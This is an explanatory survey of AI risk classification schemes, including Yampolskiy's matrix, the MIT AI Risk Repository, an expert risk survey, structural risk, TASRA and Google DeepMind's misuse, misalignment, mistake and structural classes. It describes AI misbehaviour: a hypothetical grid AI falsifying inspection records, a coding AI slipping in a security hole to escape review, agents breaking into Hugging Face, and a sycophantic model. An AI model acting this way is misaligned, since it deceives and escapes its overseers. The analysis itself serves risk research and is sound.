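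### Yampolskiy's matrix

As far as Yampolskiy knew, his was the first systematic classification of the ways an AI could become malevolent. His matrix sorts them by time, either before or after deployment, and by four causes. Three causes are external: people acting on purpose, people making mistakes, and the system's environment. The fourth is internal and applies when a system becomes dangerous by modifying itself. The table gives one of his examples for each of the eight cells.

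| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Someone deliberately trains an AI on unsafe data | Blackmailers threaten a person the AI cares about, to make it do what they want |
| By mistake | Engineers copy an unvetted person's brain as the basis for an AI, and greed and envy come with it | A system that reads its user's thoughts carries out a nightmare |
| Environment | Astronomers receive a complete AI in a signal from space, and it turns out to be unfriendly | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps a system friendly |
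| Independently | A simple "seed" AI improves itself and starts to pursue its own goals | Several AIs that are safe alone become dangerous when they work together |

Malevolent design, misuse and dysfunctional design all fit into the top two rows. Malevolent design belongs under "on purpose" before deployment, and misuse belongs under "on purpose" after it. Dysfunctional design counts as a mistake, though a bug that nobody finds before release can appear in both columns.

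Yampolskiy's matrix has no separate row for the pursuit of harmful goals. He listed goals that conflict with human values as a design mistake before deployment. His examples of mistakes after deployment included artificial accountants that bring down the economy, and protective AIs that act like overly strict parents and leave people no free will. He put a self-improving AI that takes resources other life needs in the bottom row, because it became dangerous by changing itself. The paperclip maximiser could therefore go in any of three cells, depending on whether its programmers chose the goal, a customer gave it a careless order, or the machine developed the goal itself.

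Yampolskiy acknowledged that most of the problems he described could fit several categories, and he put each one where he thought it was most likely to occur. He also accepted that dangerous properties could enter a system at both stages. For self-improving AI, he called the difference between the two stages "very blurry" and suggested dividing cases by whether the system had reached human-level intelligence.

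Some of the overlap comes from how he defined the causes. "On purpose" and "by mistake" describe what somebody intended, while "environment" and "independently" describe where the change came from. A self-improving system might remove its own safeguards deliberately or damage them by accident, but both cases go in the same row.

### From a matrix to three questions

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository. Slattery and colleagues described its current version in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026. They wanted a common scheme because authors often use one word for different risks. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

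To build the scheme they used best-fit framework synthesis, a method in which researchers take an existing classification, try to sort their material with it, and revise it where items do not fit. They started with Yampolskiy's matrix because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. After three rounds of revision they had a "Causal Taxonomy" with three questions:

- **Entity:** did a decision or action by a human or by an AI system cause the risk?
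- **Intent:** was the outcome expected or unexpected when that entity pursued its goal?
- **Timing:** did the risk occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has the answer "other", for cases that are mixed or unclear.

Coding entity and intent separately fixes the problem with Yampolskiy's rows, because an AI that removes its safeguards deliberately gets a different code from one that damages them by accident. However, it also removes the environment as a cause. A cosmic ray is neither a human nor an AI system, so it has to go under "other", which Slattery and colleagues define as human-AI interaction or an ambiguous or unspecified cause. Neither description fits well when a cosmic ray is clearly what flipped a bit.

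### Coding the three categories

In this scheme, an expected result counts as intentional even if nobody wanted it. A factory owner who dumps waste into a river to save money expects pollution, so the pollution is intentional even if the owner would prefer a clean river. An AI's act can likewise count as intentional without malice or consciousness.

The following table applies the questions to cases from earlier sections. Slattery and colleagues did not code these cases themselves.

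| Case | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dysfunctional design: the reversed reward of 2019 | Human | Unintentional | Before deployment |
| Malevolent design: an AI built to spread as a virus | Human | Intentional | Before deployment |
| Misuse: the espionage campaign of 2025 | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
| Harmful goal pursuit: the paperclip maximiser | AI | Intentional | After deployment |

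For the reversed reward, the entity is human because someone at OpenAI introduced the bug. The outcome was unintentional because the programmer wanted cheerful text and did not expect obscenities. It happened during training. The entity is also human in the espionage campaign, where people chose the victims. That outcome was intentional because they expected to obtain the victims' secrets, and it happened after Anthropic had released the model.

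The paperclip maximiser expects the harm its factories will do, so it differs from the espionage campaign only in the first column. The three categories can therefore have different codes only if the person assigning them attributes this harm to the machine rather than to the people who gave it the goal.

The choice of entity can also change whether a risk counts as intentional, as it does for the flattering version of GPT-4o. If the entity is OpenAI, the flattery was unintentional, because the company expected its changes to improve the model. If the entity is the model, someone could call the flattery intentional, because it was a predictable way to get the approval that training rewarded. A coder could therefore give the same case either the code for a design fault or the code for a harmful goal.

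The classification of the hospital scheduler is even less certain. If the person classifying it treats the software as the cause, the delays are intentional, but the damage to health may be unintentional, because the software may have no information about what happens to patients who wait longer.

The Hugging Face breach is easier to classify by entity and intent than by timing. The agents chose to break in and expected their actions to give them access. But the breach happened before deployment for the internal research model and arguably after deployment for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, so "other" is the best timing category for the event as a whole.

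Slattery and colleagues avoided some of these decisions by coding published descriptions of risks. They followed each author's wording and tried not to infer an intention that the author had not expressed. This makes the coding more faithful to the sources, but two descriptions of the same hazard can get different codes. For example, "Developers may fail to specify a safe goal" suggests a human and unintentional cause, whereas "an AI may seize resources to achieve its goal" suggests an AI and an intentional one.

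### What the repository counted

Slattery and colleagues looked for documents that proposed a broad classification of AI risks. Their original search and first consultation with experts found 17,288 unique records. Two reviewers used software that learns from their decisions and ranks promising records first. The team screened 7,945 records and stopped when the software's results suggested the rest were unlikely to be relevant. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Further recommendations up to December 2025 brought the total to 74.

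All but five of the repository's 74 documents were published after 2020, and 26 are preprints. Only four focus on AGI, and 27 do not define the type of AI they cover. The repository is therefore better evidence of how the literature treats AI risk in general than of how it treats AGI.

The team extracted 1,725 risks from these documents and coded 1,480 of them, or 86%, by cause. Most of the others gave too little information or did not meet the team's definition of a risk. One framework, for example, listed "governance - regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk.

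| Question | First answer | Second answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human, 38% | AI, 42% | 21% |
| Intent | Intentional, 35% | Unintentional, 35% | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment, 13% | After deployment, 62% | 25% |

The percentages for entity add up to 101 because of rounding, and the article gives the human share as 37% in another passage. The 30% for unclear intent is the remainder after the other two shares.

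Misuse by people requires both a human cause (38%) and an intentional outcome (35%), but the table does not report how often the two occur together. The overlap could be anything from zero to 35%, so these figures do not show how much of the literature concerns misuse.

The 21% under "other" for entity is also hard to interpret because it combines two kinds of risk. Some arise when people and AI interact, as in Missy Cummings's example of drivers who trust their cars too much. The rest were described without making clear who or what caused them. Only the first kind is evidence that a choice between human and AI is too simple. Slattery and colleagues note that existing frameworks rarely developed the idea of interaction explicitly, so better descriptions might move some risks out of "other" and some into it.

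### Coverage by subject

The repository's second classification, the "Domain Taxonomy", sorts the same risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues started from a taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues (2022), which they chose as one of the most comprehensive. It had a category for malicious uses, but many risks in their database involving AI safety, failures and limitations did not fit, so they added a domain for them. The original taxonomy thus covered misuse much better than malfunction or harmful goals.

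In the final version, misuse has its own domain, with subdomains for influence and surveillance, weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud. Malfunction and harmful goals share a domain called "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". One of its subdomains covers systems that lack capability or robustness, and another covers AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values.

The same domain also has a subdomain for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons. Its definition lists malicious people, misaligned systems and system failure as ways these capabilities may cause mass harm, so the whole three-part list appears within one subdomain.

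More than 75% of the documents discuss the domain of safety, failures and limitations. A framework that mentions only unreliable software counts toward that figure, so the share that discusses harmful goals may be lower. The main article gives no separate share for AI pursuing its own goals or for misuse. The average framework covers only eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range from one to 20. Just 7% include risks from several AI systems interacting, although the Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of cooperating agents.

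### Why the counts do not measure likelihood

A count of published risks measures how much attention authors give to each kind of risk. A framework that lists fraud, cyberattacks, propaganda and malfunction contributes three entries on misuse and one on malfunction, even if malfunctions happen every day and cyberattacks are rare. If its author had combined the first three under "misuse", the ratio would be one to one. Popular ideas are also counted repeatedly, since fifty frameworks that copy the same hazard from one another produce fifty entries.

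The selection rules also affect the counts. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that covered a single category of risk, a single industry or a single location, and documents not in English. These rules would probably exclude a detailed taxonomy of misuse alone, so the repository may understate the amount of writing on misuse.

The coding adds further uncertainty. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed some with the team, but nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes. Disagreement about one code can affect another, since whether a coder names a human or an AI as the cause can change whether the risk is coded as intentional or unintentional.

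Slattery and colleagues found nearly five times as many risks after deployment as before it, and warned that this emphasis could lead people to overlook threats from development. But they noted that the right balance depends on how frequent and severe the risks are, which their review did not measure.

### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on the likelihood and severity of risks in the 24 subdomains. The survey used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The paper's co-authors include Paul Salmon and Scott McLean of the human factors group.

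The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

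Catastrophic harm could take any of ten forms, including more than a million deaths, financial losses of more than $100 billion, a total surveillance state or the global collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing harm on this scale.

The table shows the average estimates for four risks that bear on the three-part list.

| Risk | Nearest category | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
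|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Any of the three | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Harmful goal pursuit | About 17% | 9% |
| False or misleading information | Malfunction | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The 17% is the 9% that remained plus the eight-point reduction the study reports. False information counts as a malfunction here because the definition covers only systems that produce or spread it inadvertently, and deliberate propaganda belongs to another subdomain.

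The experts therefore considered both misuse and failures of AI systems serious, but the figures do not establish which is worse. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the estimate for AI pursuing its own goals. Different groups also rated the two risks, as 84 panel members claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in AI pursuing its own goals. The five risks with the highest expected severity differed by only 0.05 on a five-point scale.

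The dangerous capabilities category makes the comparison even harder. Saeri and colleagues put a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could also come from misalignment or an accident. They acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both categories.

Each expert also chose the three risks that worried them most, and they agreed much less on priorities than a list of the top risks might suggest. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, while 22.1% chose disinformation and influence, which is also a form of misuse, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities.

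Some experts rejected the idea that an AI could have goals of its own. One argued that any harm would come from human values "imprinted into the model". In the repository's terms, this expert would classify the entity causing the harm as human rather than AI, and many cases of harmful goal pursuit would then look like design faults.

### How far to trust the estimates

Financial losses alone could meet the study's definition of catastrophe, so a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks is not a 21% chance of a million deaths. An expert who imagined expensive cybercrime could give the same answer as one who imagined a pandemic. The study first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

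The experts were also specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that everyone was rating risks in their own field. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Those tournaments used stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, so the difference alone does not show that the panel exaggerated.

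The reductions in the second scenario are similarly uncertain. The study described "pragmatic mitigations" in one sentence, so the experts may have pictured different policies. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell by nine points and the one for AI pursuing its own goals by eight, but a higher estimate can also fall further. The panel finished its work about eight months before the Hugging Face breach, so its answers do not reflect that evidence about how agents behave.

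### Intent in reported incidents

Reports of actual harm are another way to compare causes. The AI Incident Database collects such reports from the public and specialists. A tracker at MIT classifies them with the repository's questions, using a system based on a language model and built by the company Arcola AI. The database also publishes classifications under the same scheme.

According to MIT, the share of incidents with an intentional cause has risen. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. Much of the rise in intentional harm therefore probably comes from people using such tools to deceive others.

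Malfunctions can make up a smaller share of recorded incidents even as their number rises. Suppose a database has 40 malfunctions among 100 incidents in one year and 60 among 300 a few years later. The share has dropped from 40% to 20%, but the number has risen by half. More people were also using AI in the later year, so the higher number would not show that each system had become less reliable.

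The reports are an uneven sample. TIME notes that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. The victim of a voice-cloning scam knows something is wrong, and a newspaper can tell the story. The hospital scheduler might harm far more people without being reported at all, because each patient would see only a postponed appointment.

Automated sorting can introduce errors. In notes on its *Harm Taxonomy*, MIT says the language model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article describing this test has not yet been published. MIT expects some mistakes to remain and treats the trends as indicative until further analysis confirms them. MIT's severity scale also rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

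## Structural causes: the objection that accident and misuse are not enough

Asking who caused a harm, and whether they meant to, encourages people to look for one culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to this habit in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts had come to divide AI risks into accidents and misuse, and both labels tend to draw attention only to the last step in a causal chain, either the system that misbehaved or the person who misused it. Policy then concentrates on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on dangerous technology and punishment of the guilty.

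### A structural perspective

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a "structural perspective" rather than defining structural risk as a third class. This perspective examines how AI shapes, and is shaped by, the often competitive environment in which people develop and use it. Thinking in terms of accidents or misuse leads to remedies aimed at individuals, such as making an engineer more careful or changing a malicious person's motives or access. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. Google DeepMind's scheme later used a similar test to define structural risk as a separate class.

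AI can put pressure on sensible people by changing their environment. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI helped a rival find a state's hidden submarines and missiles, that state might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI system, let alone a broken or misused one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an illustration and left open how plausible it was.

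The environment in which AI systems are developed can also make them less safe. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

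One engineer could have prevented this crash by insisting that the brake stay enabled, so it is not a pure example of a risk that no individual could change. But another engineer under the same pressure might have disabled it or compromised safety in a different way. The structural explanation therefore works better for the programme's overall level of risk than for a single collision.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that one could turn this perspective into a category by defining structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, but that the category would have vague edges. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one participant placed negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that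 people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, gave competition its own category. They named four sources of risk and assigned each a type of cause. The last column of the table adds a comparison with the three-part list.

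| Source | Type of cause | What happens | Nearest part of the three-part list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | People use AI for terrorism, propaganda or repression, or deliberately release uncontrolled agents | Malevolent design and misuse |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Rivals deploy unsafe systems, or hand control to AI, in order to keep up | None: a pressure that can lead to any of the three |
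| Organisational risks | Accidental | Complex systems and weak safety practices lead to accidents, leaks and thefts | Dysfunctional design |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | Systems pursue goals against people's interests | Harmful goal pursuit |

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Yampolskiy's matrix for the four types of cause, but they changed what "environment" means. His examples included a cosmic ray and a signal from space, whereas theirs are markets and military rivalry.

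This scheme has a place for all three parts of the list, but the boundary between malfunction and harmful goals is unexpected. The reversed reward of 2019 counts as an organisational accident. The American health algorithm that used the cost of care as a measure of need appears under "rogue AIs", as a case of "proxy gaming", in which a system does well on a measurable stand-in for the real goal. The category is much tamer than its name suggests, since it would also include the hospital scheduler, which its owner could switch off at any time.

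### What accident research contributes

The section on organisations draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that complex systems will have accidents because nobody can foresee every interaction between their parts. Even parts that are harmless by themselves can interact dangerously. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a paper maintenance tag covered the indicator lights for a critical valve, so the operators failed to notice that the valve was closed.

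Other researchers have studied "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few disasters. Their staff report mistakes and near misses, and they plan for failures that have never happened. Although this research might seem to contradict Perrow, Hendrycks and colleagues draw on both. They recommend that AI developers accept that some accidents will happen and concentrate on stopping them from becoming catastrophes.

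In the "Swiss cheese model", several imperfect safeguards are layered so that each can catch faults the others miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has three independent safeguards and each misses one dangerous fault in ten, so that only one in a thousand gets past all three. If a rushed schedule makes each safeguard miss half the faults, one in eight gets through, which is 125 times as many. Organisational causes matter so much because one bad condition can weaken every safeguard at once.

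At least two layers failed before the Hugging Face breach of 2026: OpenAI's isolated test environment and its response to an early alert.

Hendrycks and colleagues separate organisational risks from races because disasters also happen without much competition. They cite the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 after the space race had largely faded, and an anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 that killed at least 66 people. Neither example clearly separates organisational failure from the pressures of a race. By their own account, NASA had put the pace of launches ahead of safety, so it was under schedule pressure even without a rival. A military laboratory during the Cold War was not obviously free of rivalry.

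### How the four sources combine

The four sources can lead to one another. A company in a race might cut spending on information security, making its models more likely to leak, and a terrorist might then use one. This single disaster would belong to three of the four categories. In another example, a hurried and poorly run laboratory mistakes improvements in general ability for improvements in safety. It builds more powerful systems sooner, has less time to learn how to control them, and loses control of one.

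Races can also make terrible risks look reasonable to each participant. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and that holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. They may accept the 10% risk. If two rivals both do so and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 19%. Both countries might prefer that neither had automated, but neither can bring this about alone.

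These percentages are hypothetical, and the 2023 paper's evidence for an actual race is mostly about haste. Microsoft's chief executive said "a race starts today" when he launched an AI search engine, and another executive at the company wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about things that could be fixed later. These remarks show that executives felt pressure, but not how much safer the product would have been without it.

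### Sorting by accountability

*TASRA*, a "taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI" (Critch and Russell, 2023), classifies harms by whose actions lead to them, whether those people form a unified group, and whether they act deliberately. It covers only harm on the scale of a whole society, and sorts cases using five yes-or-no questions, asked in order, about the people who created the technology.

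| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | **Type 1, diffusion of responsibility:** trading programs from many firms interact and crash a market | Go to the next question |
| Do the creators expect a major impact on society? | **Type 2, bigger than expected:** an advice chatbot becomes so popular that whole groups of friends quit their jobs together | Go to the next question |
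| Do they expect a substantial risk to society? | **Type 3, worse than expected:** an email assistant learns that nervous users accept more of its suggestions, and makes people distrust one another | Go to the next question |
| Do they intend the AI to harm anyone? | **Type 4, wilful indifference:** a company keeps a profitable system despite warnings that it harms users | Go to the next question |
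| Are they primarily state actors? | **Type 5, criminal weaponization:** criminals alter delivery drones to carry explosives | **Type 6, state weaponization:** a state uses armed drones for mass killing |

Type 4 covers negligence, or at least knowing negligence, which has no place in the division into accidents and misuse. Type 1 covers events such as the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from various companies together wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

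Critch and Russell call the scheme exhaustive. They modelled it on the fault trees of safety engineering, in which the branches at each point cover every possibility. They admit that exhaustiveness is a weak virtue, since sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would be exhaustive too.

The claim holds only if every question has a definite answer. A company's engineers may expect serious harm while its directors do not, and the tree has no rule for whose expectation counts. Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types leave something out, but a divided company still counts as a unified group under the first question, so Type 1 does not obviously cover it.

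A larger problem is that the questions are about creators, but misuse is usually the work of users. Suppose the espionage campaign of 2025 had damaged a whole society. Anthropic is a unified company that expects its models to have a major impact and to pose risks, and it did not intend the harm. Under the tree, the campaign would therefore count as wilful indifference, an odd description of a company that had trained its model to refuse such work. If the spies count as creators because they built the software that connected the model to their hacking tools, the campaign would instead count as state weaponization. Both are among the six types, so the scheme is still exhaustive, but it does not specify whether the spies count as creators.

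Harmful goal pursuit has no type of its own, because none of the questions is about what the AI system is trying to do. The paperclip maximiser and the reversed reward would both be "worse than expected" if their makers had foreseen a large benefit and no serious danger. The main developers may no longer be able to claim that they foresaw no serious danger. As Critch and Russell mention, leading executives signed a statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If the third question is read literally, nearly any disaster that their companies caused unintentionally would be Type 4, whether the cause was a bug or a machine with its own aims.

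Even Microsoft's chatbot Tay is hard to classify. *TASRA* suggests in a footnote that it belongs to Type 3 or perhaps Type 5, while Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it under rogue AIs.

Critch and Russell criticise Yampolskiy's matrix for assuming that a system's creators share one intention. This criticism is fair for the rows on deliberate and mistaken causes. But the matrix also includes AIs that are safe individually and dangerous in combination, so it covers at least one kind of harm that no single party causes.

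### Disempowerment without a villain

Type 1 harms can in principle be far larger than a market crash. One of Critch and Russell's stories describes a "production web" of fully automated companies that supply one another with materials, energy and machines. Firms that keep human workers go out of business because they cannot match these companies' prices. The web serves people well at first, but it can run without them, and it eventually uses up farmland and drinking water.

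*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed this worry into a general argument about economies, cultures and states. It argues that these systems serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on human work. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

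A state depends less on its workers if AI can do their work more cheaply. If a state gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages, a policy that ruins workers' health or education will eventually reduce that revenue. The same policy costs the state much less if most of its revenue comes from the profits of AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens.

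Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would relieve poverty, but it would also make citizens dependent on the state when the state depended less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from one system to another. They add that companies that profit from automation can spend some of that profit lobbying for more automation, so the systems that people expect to check one another may fail together.

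In the milder outcome, people remain rich but lose influence over what the economy produces. In the more severe one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Both could happen without any AI system scheming or malfunctioning. Individual systems may "continue to function as requested locally" while society as a whole moves away from what people want.

The milder outcome is the clearest example of harm without a malicious actor. The severe version includes governments that use AI to watch their citizens and crush protest, which is misuse by most definitions. Structural harm can also resemble harmful goal pursuit. An economy that rewards growth and ignores human welfare has an incomplete objective, like the website that maximised advertising revenue and engagement, although here the objective belongs to the market and not to a program. Kulveit and colleagues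 use the word "alignment" for both.

This is an argument about a possible future, and its main historical comparison is imperfect, since even oil states need people to staff their armies and ministries. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and another gradual scenario, points out that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. But mass unemployment could cause a fall in demand or a political revolt that stops the process early. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same incentives would weaken organised resistance, but they do not put a probability on either outcome.

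### A cause or a condition

A sceptic can accept nearly all of this and still deny that structural causes belong in a list of hazards. In the Uber case, the direct cause of harm was a car with its brake off, not competition. Each of the chains that Hendrycks and colleagues describe also ends in an attack, an accident or a loss of control. On this view, a race is like an icy road, which makes crashes more likely but is not another kind of crash.

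Much of the evidence fits this view. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to complement the accident and misuse perspectives, not replace them. Also, in the OpenAI cases of 2025 and 2026, organisational decisions such as releasing the flattering model despite testers' unease made ordinary faults more harmful. To blame competition as well, an investigator would need to know why the company made those decisions, for example whether it feared that a rival would release a model first.

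Critics of the division into accident and misuse argue that some harms would remain even if every AI system worked and every user obeyed the law. Suppose ten companies each replace their staff with reliable AI because the other nine are doing so. Each gets the savings it expected, but together they have dismissed many of their own customers. None of the ten systems malfunctioned, was used criminally or disobeyed its owner. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the loss of privacy as a more familiar example, since AI can make personal data cheaper to collect and more profitable to sell without any accident or obvious misuse.

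The sceptic could answer that the fault then lies in the law, which should have protected the workers or the data. That may be right, but it concedes the main point, that the fault lies neither in an AI system nor in anyone's use of one. Locating the fault elsewhere also changes the remedy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and the work of many agents, concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

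The objection holds for only some structural causes. When a race leads to a disabled brake or a stolen model, the three-part list already covers the hazard, and the structural account explains why it became more likely. The list does not cover the example of the ten companies, unless "goal pursuit at the expense of other domains" can apply to a market as well as a machine.

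## Sorting by intent: Google DeepMind's four classes

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* puts structural risk in its own class, alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. Shah and colleagues group hazards by the defences they need. This leads them to sort mainly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because stopping a hostile person takes different measures from stopping a hostile AI system.

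The following table turns their definitions into questions.

| Question | If yes |
|---|---|
| Did a user deliberately get the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent? | Misuse |
| Did the AI know that it was causing harm the developer did not intend? | Misalignment |
| Did a short series of the AI's outputs directly cause harm that neither the AI nor its user foresaw? | Mistake |
| Did several people, organisations or AI systems produce the harm together, so that changing any one of them would not have prevented it? | Structural risk |

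Shah and colleagues warn that their scheme is "not a categorization", since a case can belong to several of the areas or to none. Anyone sorting a case should therefore ask all four questions, even after answering yes to one.

Mistakes and structural risks also differ in speed. A mistake happens so quickly that the society around the AI stays roughly the same, whereas a structural harm builds up slowly enough that people could in principle have intervened.

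### One burnt-out power line

Suppose an AI runs a city's power grid and sends too much current through a worn transmission line. The line burns out and the city loses power.

In the misuse version, a saboteur logs in with an engineer's stolen password and orders the overload. In the misalignment version, the AI overloads the line without being told to. The developer rewarded it in training for low repair costs, and it learned to put off repairs and alter the records that inspectors read. It has data showing that the line is worn. In the mistake version, the AI lacks that data, perhaps because an inspector wrote it on a paper form that nobody typed in. Shah and colleagues use a similar example, in which an AI does not know that a line needs maintenance.

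The structural version involves more than one company. Suppose ten suppliers share a network, and each has its AI cut spare capacity because customers buy from whoever is cheapest. During a heatwave, none of them has power to spare, and the line overloads. A supplier that kept a reserve would have lost customers, and its reserve alone would have been too small to prevent the overload.

An engineer could not tell these cases apart by looking at the melted cable. She would need the login records, the AI's training history, the paper form and the suppliers' accounts.

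### What it means for an AI to know

Whether a harm counts as misalignment or a mistake depends on what information the AI had. Shah and colleagues call an AI's behaviour misaligned if its outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect the factor, even if the AI could not put it into words.

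An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. For example, if an AI jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the tasteless joke is a mistake.

This makes misalignment a much larger class than scheming. It includes loan software biased against minorities and chatbots that agree with whatever their users think. Shah and colleagues also count bad inputs to training, such as a flawed reward, as intrinsic reasons. By that standard, the flattering GPT-4o of 2025 and the 2019 model whose reward had the wrong sign were both misaligned, although the three-part list would put them under dysfunctional design. Faults that come from missing information or ability count as mistakes, so the scheme splits malfunction between misalignment and mistakes.

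These terms can mislead because sources define similar terms differently. Google DeepMind (2025) called mistakes "accidents" when it announced the paper. Amodei and colleagues (2016) had also used "accidents" for the results of badly chosen objectives. "Knowing" is broader than the AI Risk Repository's "intentional", which covers only harm that is an expected result of pursuing a goal.

The hospital scheduler shows why the broad definition matters. It may have no information about patients' health, so in the everyday sense it does not know that it is harming anyone. But it postpones long appointments because its goal rewards short average waits, and its designers would presumably reject that reason if they saw the effects. So the scheduler is misaligned under the precise definition, though someone who had read only the one-sentence version would probably call its behaviour a mistake.

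Investigators may also be unable to tell what a system knew. If a probe finds information about the line's wear inside the grid AI, that information may still not have influenced the decision. If the probe finds none, either the information was absent or the probe was too weak. In 2025, Shah and colleagues considered research on the inner workings of models too immature to show whether an AI was only pretending to be aligned. In an unclear case, a cautious developer would give the AI better information and also watch it as if it were hiding something.

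### Why two classes get most of the attention

The paper covers only "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity, so a blackout in one city would not qualify. Shah and colleagues think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause harm on that scale, because mistakes involve no adversary trying to get round ordinary safety engineering. Where attackers are a concern, defences strong enough to stop them should also stop accidents.

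Google DeepMind sees two settings where a mistake might still be catastrophic. An AI doing research could invent something very dangerous without realising it, and armies under competitive pressure could deploy AI in situations where a single error would be disastrous. For extreme situations, one of its suggestions is not to use AI.

The military example weakens their case for setting mistakes aside because it shows that competition can remove the precautions the case relies on. The case would be weaker still if Hägele and colleagues are right that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

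Structural risks are a much bigger class, and addressing them requires new norms or institutions. Shah and colleagues think people may first have to decide through politics what would count as a solution.

Google DeepMind worries most about "deceptive alignment", in which an AI has a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not share, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. In its example, an AI writes software and earns a reward each time its developers put one of its changes into use. The AI learns to aim for getting its changes accepted rather than writing good code. Once the developers trust it and check its work less, it slips in a security hole that lets it install later changes without review.

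In 2025 they thought it very likely that AI would become able to plan in this way, and they considered flawed rewards hard to avoid. They were least sure whether training would give an AI a harmful long-term goal. They had not yet observed this and put its likelihood anywhere from very low to plausible.

### The defences for each

To prevent misuse, a developer first works out how an attacker could cause severe harm, then tests whether the model has the abilities the attack would require. The developer needs special safeguards only if the model has these abilities. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests and protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights need protection because a thief can often remove the refusals with a little extra training.

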